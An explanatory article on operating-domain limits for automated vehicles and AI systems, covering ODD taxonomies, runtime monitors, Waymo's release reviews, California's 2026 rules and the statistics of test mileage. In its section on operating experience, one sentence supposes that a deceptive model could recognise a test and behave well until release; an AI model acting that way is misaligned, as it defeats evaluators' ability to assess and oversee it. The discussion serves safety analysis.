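# Operating-domain limits for AI systems, and whether risk assessments made before incidents can set them

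## What an operating-domain limit is and how it is written

An operating-domain limit is a rule that sets the conditions, places, times, users, tasks or powers within which an automated system may operate. For example, a driverless shuttle may be allowed to run only on one campus and only by day, and a software agent may be allowed to read a company's invoices but not pay them. The idea took shape in automated driving, where engineers needed a way to state that a car able to drive itself on a dry motorway might be dangerous in a snowbound village. Aviation, railway and factory engineers have since borrowed it, and some researchers want to apply it to language models and software agents, whose failures seldom injure anyone directly. People disagree about whether analysis alone can set good limits before anything has gone wrong.

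The usual starting point is a definition in J3016, a document from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for the vehicle industry. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could). It defines the operational design domain, or ODD, as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is "specifically designed to function" (SAE, 2021). These can include weather, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle operates only inside a military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. In another, a lorry collects parts at a sea port and carries them by one prescribed route, in daytime, to a distribution centre 30 miles away.

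All the conditions have to hold at once. The base vehicle is outside its domain after sunset, even if it is inside the fence and doing 20 mph. Modest technology can be enough when the domain is narrow. SAE points out that airport shuttles have run without drivers for decades because a fixed course and physical barriers limit what they have to handle.

An ODD is a designer's statement, whereas an operating-domain limit is a rule. The two often coincide, but J3016 by itself imposes no requirements, and a regulator can make a manufacturer's ODD binding or permit only part of it. SAE also acknowledges in a footnote that manufacturers may set an ODD for business reasons unrelated to the technology's capabilities, such as revenue potential, so an ODD boundary does not prove that anyone found a hazard beyond it.

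### What goes into a written domain

Two later documents supply the vocabulary for writing out a domain in full. Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), written for the British Standards Institution (BSI), divides operating conditions into three branches, each with many sub-branches. It includes a real domain from an off-road vehicle trial by the Capri project at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), kept the three branches, and BSI (2025) has since turned its own document into a guide to applying the ISO standard.

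| Branch | What it covers | Entries for the Capri trial |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road types, lanes, junctions, surfaces, tunnels and bridges | Shared space only, no public roads; slopes and curves allowed; no ice, flooding, potholes or ruts |
| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain, snow, fog and dust, light, connectivity | Wind up to 15 m/s; rain up to 10 mm/h; light or moderate snow; day and night |
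| Dynamic elements | Other traffic, and the vehicle's own speed | Vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists, animals, non-motorized traffic |

The meaning of a rainfall limit depends on how the rain is measured. Rain varies over seconds and over tens of metres, so the rate at the vehicle can be far above the weather-radar average for the surrounding area. Khastgir therefore requires every rainfall limit to include the time interval and area over which it applies, but the Capri entry includes neither.

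Under both taxonomies, a broad condition includes everything beneath it unless the author qualifies it. "Rain" alone includes a cloudburst, so a system fit only for light rain needs the entry "under 2.5 mm/h". In the Capri papers, the checklist version of a domain permits snow and standing water on the ground only in small depths, but the prose version of the same domain omits the depth limit. Prose can, however, express dependencies between conditions. It can allow motorways except in rain, while a checklist has one box for motorways, which the author ticks or leaves blank.

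### The domain as a region

Written like this, a domain is a region in a space of measurable conditions. Give every condition its own axis, so that a list of readings $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ describes the situation at one moment. The simplest domain is then

$$D = \{x : l_i \le x_i \le u_i \text{ for every } i\}$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest permitted values of condition $i$. This is a box, and conditional rules cut pieces out of it. ISO's example is a vehicle that may travel at up to 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain. On a plot of speed against rainfall, that domain is a block no higher than 40 with a single spike up to 70 where rainfall is zero. (Khastgir's earlier text has the same figures in miles per hour, so nobody should take them for engineering results.) Time can be an axis as well: ISO allows a boundary such as "up to two minutes of heavy rain".

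*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses an imaginary machine-learning component that helps an aircraft take off to show how the domain in the specification, the domain covered by the training data and the domain met in operation can differ. The component's written domain runs from a standstill to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. The engineers have too little training data from below sea level, so they restrict the model to sea level and above. The component then goes into service on cargo aircraft, which are heavier and often pass Mach 0.4 on take-off, so the domain it meets in operation extends to Mach 0.5.

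A missing parameter is harder to notice than a wrong bound, which becomes visible once somebody exceeds it. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that falls inside the written region but would have fallen outside it if the limit had included one more parameter. Checking the existing bounds more carefully won't catch this error. ISO assumes that in practice no written ODD will cover every condition in the place where a vehicle actually runs, which it calls the target operational domain. Much of the disagreement between the rival views is about how many missing parameters people can find by thinking ahead.

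Operating domains can also be written for systems that don't drive. The French research programme Confiance AI and the carmaker Renault wrote one for a model that inspects photographs of welds on a production line and labels each weld OK, defective or unknown. According to Confiance AI's *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, the image brightness must be between 60 and 140 (the organisers give the unit as lumens), the weld may be rotated by up to 10 degrees either way, and the part may be up to 5 millimetres out of position. For any image outside those bounds, the model must return "unknown", and a human operator inspects the weld.

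*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) recommends the welding domain as an example for railways but misstates the permitted rotation. It gives 30 degrees either way, while the page it cites and a later page on the same case, *Renault Welding inspection*, both give 10. The error is harmless in a survey, but on a production line it would triple the range of angles that the model accepts.

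The brightness bound is also not strict because the organisers gave contestants a different test from the number in the domain's description. When contestants asked how to treat dark or blurred images, the organisers replied in Confiance AI's *FAQ* that the boundary lies where the human eye can no longer make out the weld. They called one dim photograph an ambiguous case near that boundary.

### Stating, justifying, detecting and enforcing

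Stating a limit, justifying it, detecting when it is crossed and enforcing it are four separate jobs, though people tend to treat them as one when they speak of a system "having an ODD". For the vehicle on the military base, the stated limit is that it may drive only inside the fence, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The justification might be evidence that at 25 mph the vehicle can stop within the distance its cameras cover by day. Equipment on board detects a crossing, using a light sensor, a positioning signal and a speedometer. The limit could be enforced by software that prevents the motor from starting after dusk, or by a dispatcher who keeps the keys.

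Any of these can fail even when the others succeed. A limit can be precise but have no evidence behind it, or have excellent evidence but no sensor that could tell when the vehicle has crossed it. ISO 34503 covers how to state a domain, but not the basic test procedures for the conditions or the requirements for monitoring them. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* covers the rest. It says developers must show that the vehicle is safe within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If developers cannot show enough safety inside the domain, they should consider narrowing it.

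The base vehicle can illustrate most of the terms used to justify a limit. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as low sun that blinds the front camera. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, which here means how often the blinded vehicle would hit someone and how badly it would hurt them at 25 mph. A pre-incident risk assessment is an analysis of hazards, likelihoods and severities made before the relevant kind of incident has occurred. Engineers would list low sun as a hazard and estimate its effects before the vehicle has had any accidents. A safeguard review is a check of whether the protections around a system work well enough for the planned use. Reviewers might shine a lamp into the camera to see if the vehicle slows. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated domain. For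 the base vehicle, this would be an argument from the test results that it may carry supplies around the base by day.

How much evidence a safety case needs depends on how much risk people will tolerate. Railway standards set numerical limits on that risk. The strictest is fewer than one hazardous failure per function in 100 million hours, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom. They compare this with the typical accuracy target for AI models, which is 80 to 99 percent. Accuracy is measured per answer and the railway limit per hour, but the gap is wide enough that, by their account, railways do not currently use AI in safety-critical functions.

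Accuracy can also make a model look better than it is. Of the 22,851 weld photographs in the Renault data, only 500 show a defect, so a program that passed every weld would be right almost 98 percent of the time. The organisers' scoring penalises some errors more than others. Passing a defective weld as sound carries a critical penalty because it endangers safety.

A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether the system is still inside its domain. In ISO's scheme, the automated driving system compares the conditions around it with the written ODD, and it should do this early enough to respond before reaching the boundary. A brief lapse in a required condition does not always count as an exit. SAE describes a highway feature that needs visible lane lines but can continue through a short faded stretch by using a digital map and following the car ahead. If the lines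 are missing for longer, it prompts the human to take over.

Machine-learning systems need other checks besides whether the stated operating conditions hold. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that check from two others, using a system that finds the runway in landing images as its test case. One of these looks for inputs unlike the training data, and the other looks for signs, inside the model or in its output, that the model is about to be wrong. A model may handle an unusual image correctly and fail on an ordinary one, so a monitor can correctly report that an input is inside the domain when the model's answer is wrong. The paper also observes that engineers mostly turn to machine learning when they cannot fully specify the operating domain.

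If necessary, enforcing an operating-domain limit on the road ends with the vehicle in a minimal risk condition. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE, 2021) defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The driver must bring it about at Levels 1 and 2, and a person who stands ready to take over must do so at Level 3. At Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to do it alone. For example, a Level 4 vehicle with a failing component might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and summon help.

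Stopping does not always minimise risk, so SAE has designers weigh the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place. This choice later mattered a good deal in robotaxi incidents. The manoeuvre also requires a working system. If the driving computer has lost all power, a separate vehicle function can only stop the vehicle where it is.

ISO also mentions milder forms of enforcement, such as a degraded mode with lower performance or a handover to a human. The welding model's "unknown" is a handover of this kind. It is an easy one because, unlike a car in traffic, a weld can wait for an inspector. It is less clear whether a chatbot or software agent has a way to stop safely, as a car can on the hard shoulder.

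An incident is an event in operation in which a system causes harm or comes close to it, such as the base vehicle, blinded by the sun, braking a foot short of a soldier. A non-physical failure is one whose direct effect is on information, money, rights, decisions or mental health, as when a software agent pays a forged invoice. The distinction between physical and non-physical failures is not always clear. When a welding model passes a bad weld, the direct effect is a false label, but the weld may give way months later and cause physical harm.

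People who share this vocabulary disagree about where a limit should come from. Some would set it first, using hazard analysis and safeguard review, and let the system operate only inside it. Others would start with a small domain and use the operating record to decide when to widen it. A third group, including the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf in her taxonomy for general AI, holds that systems acting through words, data and decisions need written operating domains just as vehicles do. A fourth group doubts that anyone can list the operating conditions of a general-purpose model, and would instead limit what the model can do and who has access to it.

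## The case for setting limits before deployment

People who want limits set before deployment point out that a company relying on operating experience finds dangerous conditions only after someone has run into them. A software update can then keep other vehicles from repeating the failure, but it can't help the person already harmed. In October 2023, for example, a human hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

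The people at risk also never agreed to take part. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows members of the public to ride in a test car if nobody charges them. Those passengers have chosen to get in, unlike a cyclist in the next lane. Before a commercial launch, a company must notify local authorities in writing of the roads, days and times of operation, but this is not a request for permission. Pedestrians aren't asked about learner drivers either, but a learner must pass a test before driving alone. Supporters of prior limits want a similar requirement for AI systems.

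Developers can often name the dangerous conditions without waiting for an accident. The rules in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* mention snow, fog, black ice, wet roads and construction zones as conditions in which a vehicle may be unable to drive itself reliably. An analyst could also have written down the Cruise hazard beforehand, since after any collision a person may be lying under the car. (It surely looks more obvious in hindsight than it would have as one line in a long list.)

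The argument is weaker when mistakes are easy to undo. If the welding model might send too many photographs to the human inspector, for example, trying it out may take less work than analysing the risk beforehand.

### From a hazard to a limit

Engineers go through the written domain entry by entry and identify what could go wrong in each condition. They estimate how often each hazard would arise and how much harm it could cause, then compare this risk with the level someone has decided to tolerate. If the risk is too high, they can exclude the condition from the domain, limit how often the vehicle encounters it, or add a safeguard that makes a failure less likely or less harmful.

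Take a car that sometimes drives into lanes closed for road works. All the figures in this example are invented. The car meets a closed lane once every 10,000 km, or 100 times per million km, and wrongly enters one in 50. That makes 2 wrong entries per million km. People may be working behind the cones, so the company tolerates only 0.1. It decides to keep the car away from every closure it knows about in advance, and its list covers 90% of them. The remaining rate of wrong entries is

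$$r = n \times p \times (1 - c)$$

where $n$ is the number of closures the car would meet per million km, $p$ is the share it wrongly enters, and $c$ is the share of closures on the list. Here $r = 100 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. The limit has removed nine-tenths of the risk, and the car still makes twice as many wrong entries as the company tolerates.

| Invented case | Closures met per million km | Share wrongly entered | Wrong entries per million km |
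|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Avoid listed closures, 90% coverage | 10 | 1 in 50 | 0.2 |
| Avoid listed closures, 95% coverage | 5 | 1 in 50 | 0.1 |
| 90% coverage and a better cone detector | 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 90% coverage, but unlisted closures are harder | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |

The company can reach its tolerance by improving the list or the car. Either way, the limit depends on the data that trigger it, and the last row shows how those data can mislead. Road crews plan the listed closures and put out proper signs, while an unlisted closure may be due to a burst water main and marked by a police car parked across the lane. Suppose the car wrongly enters one in 20 unlisted closures and one in 60 listed ones. Its overall record is still one in 50, but the limit now leaves 0.5 wrong entries per million km, five times the tolerated level.

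Capping the fleet's mileage would not change these rates. At 0.2 wrong entries per million km, a fleet that drives 5 million km a year would average one a year, and a fleet that drives 50 million would average ten. A cap therefore helps only if the company has set its tolerance in events per year.

Analysis lets the company estimate each factor separately without endangering anyone, which is a large advantage over waiting for incidents. The company can use road-work permits to estimate how often lanes close, and 500 staged closures on a test track should produce about ten wrong entries. On public roads, the car would drive 500,000 km on average before its first. Showing by driving alone that the car meets the tolerance would take far longer. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per million km, the fleet would need to drive about 30 million km without a wrong entry, because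 a fleet with a true rate of 0.1 has a 5% chance ($e^{-3}$) of having none over that distance. The weakness of analysis is that staged closures may be easier than real ones, in which case the estimated rate will be precise but too low.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

Waymo, a robotaxi company, reviews each combination of vehicle, software and place before it launches. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) describe the technology in three layers: hardware, driving behaviour and operations. In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) call these layers architectural, behavioural and in-service operational, and look for hazards in each. A problem in any layer could send a car into a closed lane. A failed sensor might miss the cones, the software might detect the cones but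 miscalculate where the closure starts, or a member of staff might forget to load the morning's list of closures.

For each cause of a hazard, Waymo's analysts estimate the probability and the worst plausible severity before any mitigation. They compare the resulting risk with a target and look for a mitigation if it exceeds the target. This is the same procedure as in the closed-lane example, but at Waymo it is only the first of twelve acceptance criteria.

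| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards, their causes and the mitigations | All |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and with what consequences | Architectural |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement | All |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a reference driver when another road user creates a conflict | Behavioural |
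| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark | Behavioural |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded vehicles | Behavioural |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Behavioural |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Behavioural |
| High-severity assessment | Foreseeable scenarios that could cause serious injury | Behavioural |
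| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause | Architectural, behavioural |
| Risk management | Missing requirements, and risks that remain after mitigation | All |
| Field safety | New sources of harm in the operating fleet | All |

In the high-severity assessment, analysts indirectly measure what they have missed by tracking how often new scenarios with high injury potential turn up. If the list is still growing quickly, it is probably far from complete. This is one of the few practical ways to address missing parameters, although it can't reveal a scenario that nobody has yet come across.

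Waymo has people weigh the twelve results together rather than add them into one number. Favarò and colleagues write that this is necessary because nobody can currently produce a fully quantitative total for a system this complex. The specialist in charge of each method reports to a steering committee, which drafts a recommendation for a Safety Board of executives.

The board decides whether a release will run and how, and in deciding how, it turns the analysis into an operating-domain limit. It can exclude denser fog from the domain, start with part of the fleet or cap the fleet's total mileage. It can also allow more miles in some cities than in others. Two cities may both fall within the permitted range of rainfall, but one may be much wetter, and Waymo may know less about how its cars will perform there.

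The board's approval is based on a prediction. Waymo uses simulation, closed courses and public-road tests to estimate how a release will perform in a given domain, and later compares the estimate with the fleet's actual performance. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes this comparison as validating the predictions in real life. Favarò and colleagues complain that people often confuse predictions with observations. Even when cars have a good observed crash record on city streets, the claim that they are ready for freeways is a forecast. If the fleet does worse than forecast, Waymo can suspend all or part of the service.

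The forecast also relies on experience, since Waymo bases its predicted collision rate partly on real and simulated collisions and near misses from earlier operation. By September 2020 its cars had driven 74,000 miles without a human driver. According to the California State Assembly, they drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. A review in 2025 could therefore draw on a great deal of evidence that the 2020 review lacked. This means Waymo's method supports extending a domain carefully more than it supports setting the first one by analysis alone.

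Outsiders can't check where Waymo sets its safety thresholds. Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets, though they refer readers to other publications on how Waymo sets some of them. They want industry and regulators to agree first on which measures to use, then on minimum benchmarks. In the meantime, Waymo sets its own targets and decides whether it has met them, though a separate internal team writes the safety case and another internal reviewer checks that team's work for bias.

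### Domains for one component, and domains from data

A machine-learning model is usually one part of a larger system, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for two domains. The operational domain covers the whole system, and the ODD covers the part that contains the model, which EASA calls the AI/ML constituent. Carmakers use ODD differently, to mean the domain of the whole vehicle.

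EASA sets objectives for these domains but leaves the method to developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method. Developers first describe who will use the system and what for, including scenarios in which the system is outside the conditions it was designed for. They define the system's operational domain, divide the system into functions and decide which functions the model will perform. Then they define the model's domain in finer detail, with the range and distribution of each parameter. The distribution matters because training data could span 0 to 15,000 feet and still come almost entirely from sea level. Developers use the model's domain to check whether their data are complete and representative, and to decide what the component should do with inputs outside it.

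The take-off model from Kaakai and colleagues, for instance, is allowed to run only at sea level and above. If the aircraft will still use runways below sea level, another part of the system has to do the model's job there. A developer who writes only one domain may not notice that narrowing the model's domain creates this requirement.

The 2025 paper tests its method on pyCASX, a system for avoiding mid-air collisions. Such systems rely on tables of precalculated advice that are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. Neural networks can compress the tables but lose some information. Earlier researchers proposed Safety Net, a hybrid design that saves memory and still guarantees correct data. They added a safeguard rather than excluding the conditions in which the network errs. Aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems when the paper appeared in November 2025, so this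 work could not yet lead to a certificate.

Experts sometimes can't say how the parameters of a domain depend on one another. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded operation instead. They treat each recorded state of the system as the centre of a bell-shaped region. A new state $x$ gets a score $\alpha_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for its closeness to recorded state $i$, and the $N$ scores combine as

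$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

If two nearby recorded states give scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the total is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The new state is inside the domain if its total reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using held-out data, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of ordinary states. If they also have examples of forbidden states, they shrink the regions around recorded states near the forbidden ones until every forbidden example scores below a low ceiling.

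The method can represent curved domains and domains with holes. A simpler approach wraps the tightest convex surface around all the data, which fills in any hole. Christensen and colleagues compared the two on a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, after cutting a region out of its domain. The convex surface wrongly accepted 55% of test points from the removed region, while the new method accepted 4%. That fell to about half a percent once the researchers had supplied points from the region as forbidden examples.

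With the full data for this system (622,110 recorded states), more than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the known domain. But with the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of ordinary states, the method accepted only 59% of the test states that belonged in the domain, and only 46% for a companion system that advises on turns. It rejected so many because the 10% cap applies to states that resemble the recordings, and the recordings did not cover large parts of either domain. An operator who adopted such a limit would give up many usable conditions.

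A more serious problem, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method shows where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If the invented car had driven past unlisted lane closures for a year without incident, but only by luck, its data would put those closures inside the domain, and it would still take a hazard analysis to remove them.

### Rules that require proof first

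California's new rules for automated vehicles, adopted on 28 April 2026, write much of this reasoning into law. Before testing on public roads, a company must test its vehicles in controlled conditions that resemble each intended domain as closely as practicable. It must then complete two phases of road testing, first with a safety driver and then without one, before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

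Those distances are too short to test reliably for a rare hazard. In 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km), the invented car would meet eight lane closures and have an 85% chance of handling them all correctly. Even over 500,000 miles, it would have a 20% chance of making no mistakes at closures. The mileage rule can catch a car that drives badly in ordinary traffic, but judgments about rarer hazards have to rest on analysis.

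California therefore also requires a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. It must cover equipment faults, the safety of the intended function, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations, and the DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The definition doesn't set a numerical limit for "unreasonable", so it has the same gap as Waymo's paper. The rules no longer include the DMV's earlier test for approval, which was whether the vehicles were safe to operate on public roads.

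The applicant must also state the domain and certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it. It has to name the conditions that the vehicles can't handle reliably and describe what they do on meeting one. After that, the company needs approval before it can:

- change the level of automation
- add a type of road
- raise the top speed by more than 15 mph
- enter a new area
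- remove a restricted condition
- add a make or model of vehicle
- change the days or hours of operation

Each of these requires an updated safety case and, for most light vehicles, at least 25,000 test miles in the new domain. New software and a larger fleet are not on the list, though both are reasons for a review under Waymo's own method. A company that doubled its fleet would double its expected number of wrong lane entries without triggering this clause.

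The DMV can now also shrink a fleet, narrow its operating domain, shorten its hours or require a person in the vehicle. The California State Assembly explains that under the 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary cut of half the fleet. The DMV can impose the new restrictions immediately, before anyone is hurt, if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a condition likely to cause severe injury before an investigation could finish.

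Emergency geofencing deals with closures that no list could include in advance. A police officer, firefighter or emergency dispatcher can send the company a message naming an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. In the closed-lane example, this would raise the list's coverage, but not to 100%, because an official at a busy scene has to remember to send the message. The two-minute limit also covers only the company's instruction, so cars may take longer to leave, and a car travelling at 40 km/h covers more than a kilometre in two minutes.

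The United Nations has taken a similar approach. Its forum for vehicle regulations adopted an international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A companion global technical regulation calls for virtual, track and road testing, a safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

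The regulation is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the draft will become UN Regulation No. 185 at the end of January 2027. It won't bind countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it.

UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product and show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. The rules contain relatively few fixed tests. In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria (session report, GlobalAutoRegs). A fixed test would be easier to enforce, but a manufacturer could tune a car to pass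 it. Without one, a lot depends on how demanding the auditors are. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not the "definitive validation of this technology".

In July 2026 San Francisco's mayor demanded tests for extraordinary conditions. The city had faced such conditions in December 2025, when a large power cut knocked out traffic signals and Waymo cars stopped in the road. An analyst could easily have listed dark traffic signals as a hazard and estimated how often a car would meet one. But the closed-lane calculation spreads such encounters evenly over a million kilometres, while a power cut puts a large part of the fleet in front of dark signals on the same evening. California's new reports on stranded vehicles must include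 whether several cars from one manufacturer were stuck at the same time.

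## The case for letting operating experience set the limits

People who want operating experience to set the limits worry more about hazards that no analyst would list than about ones like dark traffic signals. Brake pads wear out in a way that engineers understand and can plan for, but software fails when an input exposes a design flaw, which has often been there since release. Engineers fix the flaws they know about, so those left in a finished system are mostly ones nobody noticed. A limit set in advance keeps the system away from dangers its assessors imagined, but it may not protect against others.

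Expensive and carefully checked systems have had very large flaws of this kind. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give two examples from spaceflight. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first control system of the Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, add the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where an assessment made before operation was badly wrong. These are famous disasters, so we can't infer from them how often such assessments fail.

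Assessors have even more to anticipate with language models. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) points out that a model has too many possible uses to check, that some dangers arise only when it interacts with other systems or with hostile users, and that some harms take time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until release. Users can make a released model more capable by connecting it to tools or running it as an agent, and assessors can't test it with tools that don't exist yet.

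### The area that analysis cannot reach

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's design isn't good enough for the situation. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The invented examples below use the car from the previous section that sometimes drives into closed lanes.

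| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a closure on the morning's list, which the car avoids | Area 2: an unlisted closure, which the car sometimes enters |
| Unknown | Area 4: a lane closed for a film shoot, which nobody tested but the car handles well | Area 3: floodlights reflected in wet tarmac, which hide the cones from the camera |

Hazard analysis works on area 2, where engineers can estimate and reduce each risk. They can also shrink area 3 by searching for new scenarios. An unknown dangerous scenario may involve a factor that nobody has thought of or an untried combination of familiar ones, according to the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021). Just 20 conditions that are each present or absent can combine in more than a million ways. A computer can search such combinations, but it can't search for a factor that is missing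 from its list.

The search also doesn't show how much of area 3 is left. ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but has no measure for the size of the hazardous set, as the review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out. Counting scenarios wouldn't measure the risk either, because a thousand rare and mild ones may carry less risk than one that is common and deadly. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the standard requires developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly, but to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

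Statistics can deal with area 3 because a random sample of real driving contains scenarios from all four areas in the proportions in which they occur. The sample can therefore include hazards that nobody identified beforehand, such as the floodlights.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction $p$ of its uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ uses without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the failure rate that would leave only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

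$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a developer tests a chatbot in 10,000 conversations and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At a million conversations a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show whether it is. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 million test conversations without a failure.

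Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to cars. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet must drive

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-0.95)}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx \frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

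without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles can be enough to test for them. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before release.

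Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic still holds, but a fleet can now drive the distance they calculated. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them since the end of March, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At that pace the fleet covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. It can drive that far because it is already in commercial service. This helps the case for learning from operation, since the evidence they wanted before release became available only after it.

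However, the record includes a death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit the rider, according to Tucson.com's article *Data*. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts every death, whoever was at fault. With one death on record, making the same claim with 95% confidence requires about 435 million miles. Clubic reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

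The $3/n$ rule is also a best case because a good system can fail the test. Take a system that fails once in 2,000 uses when its users would tolerate one failure in 1,000. It has only a 22% chance of getting through the required 3,000 uses without a failure. A developer who wants no more than a 5% chance of rejecting this system, and no more than a 5% chance of accepting one that fails at the tolerated rate, needs about 31,500 tests. (This uses a standard sample-size formula that Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, recommends for AI systems.)

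### Why a domain needs probabilities

All of this assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Wiesbrock gives the example of a program that tells dogs from cats in photographs and correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly and included both animals, but neither used them in the proportions found in Germany.

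A list of permitted conditions doesn't determine how often a system will fail. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) defines a domain as a probability distribution over scenarios instead of a set of them. In its example, a car drives in a city where difficult scenarios make up 14% of the total in autumn and winter but 9% in spring and summer. If the car failed in one difficult scenario in 1,000 and never otherwise, it would fail 1.4 times per 10,000 scenarios in the colder months and 0.9 times in the warmer ones, though the same list of permitted conditions could apply all year.

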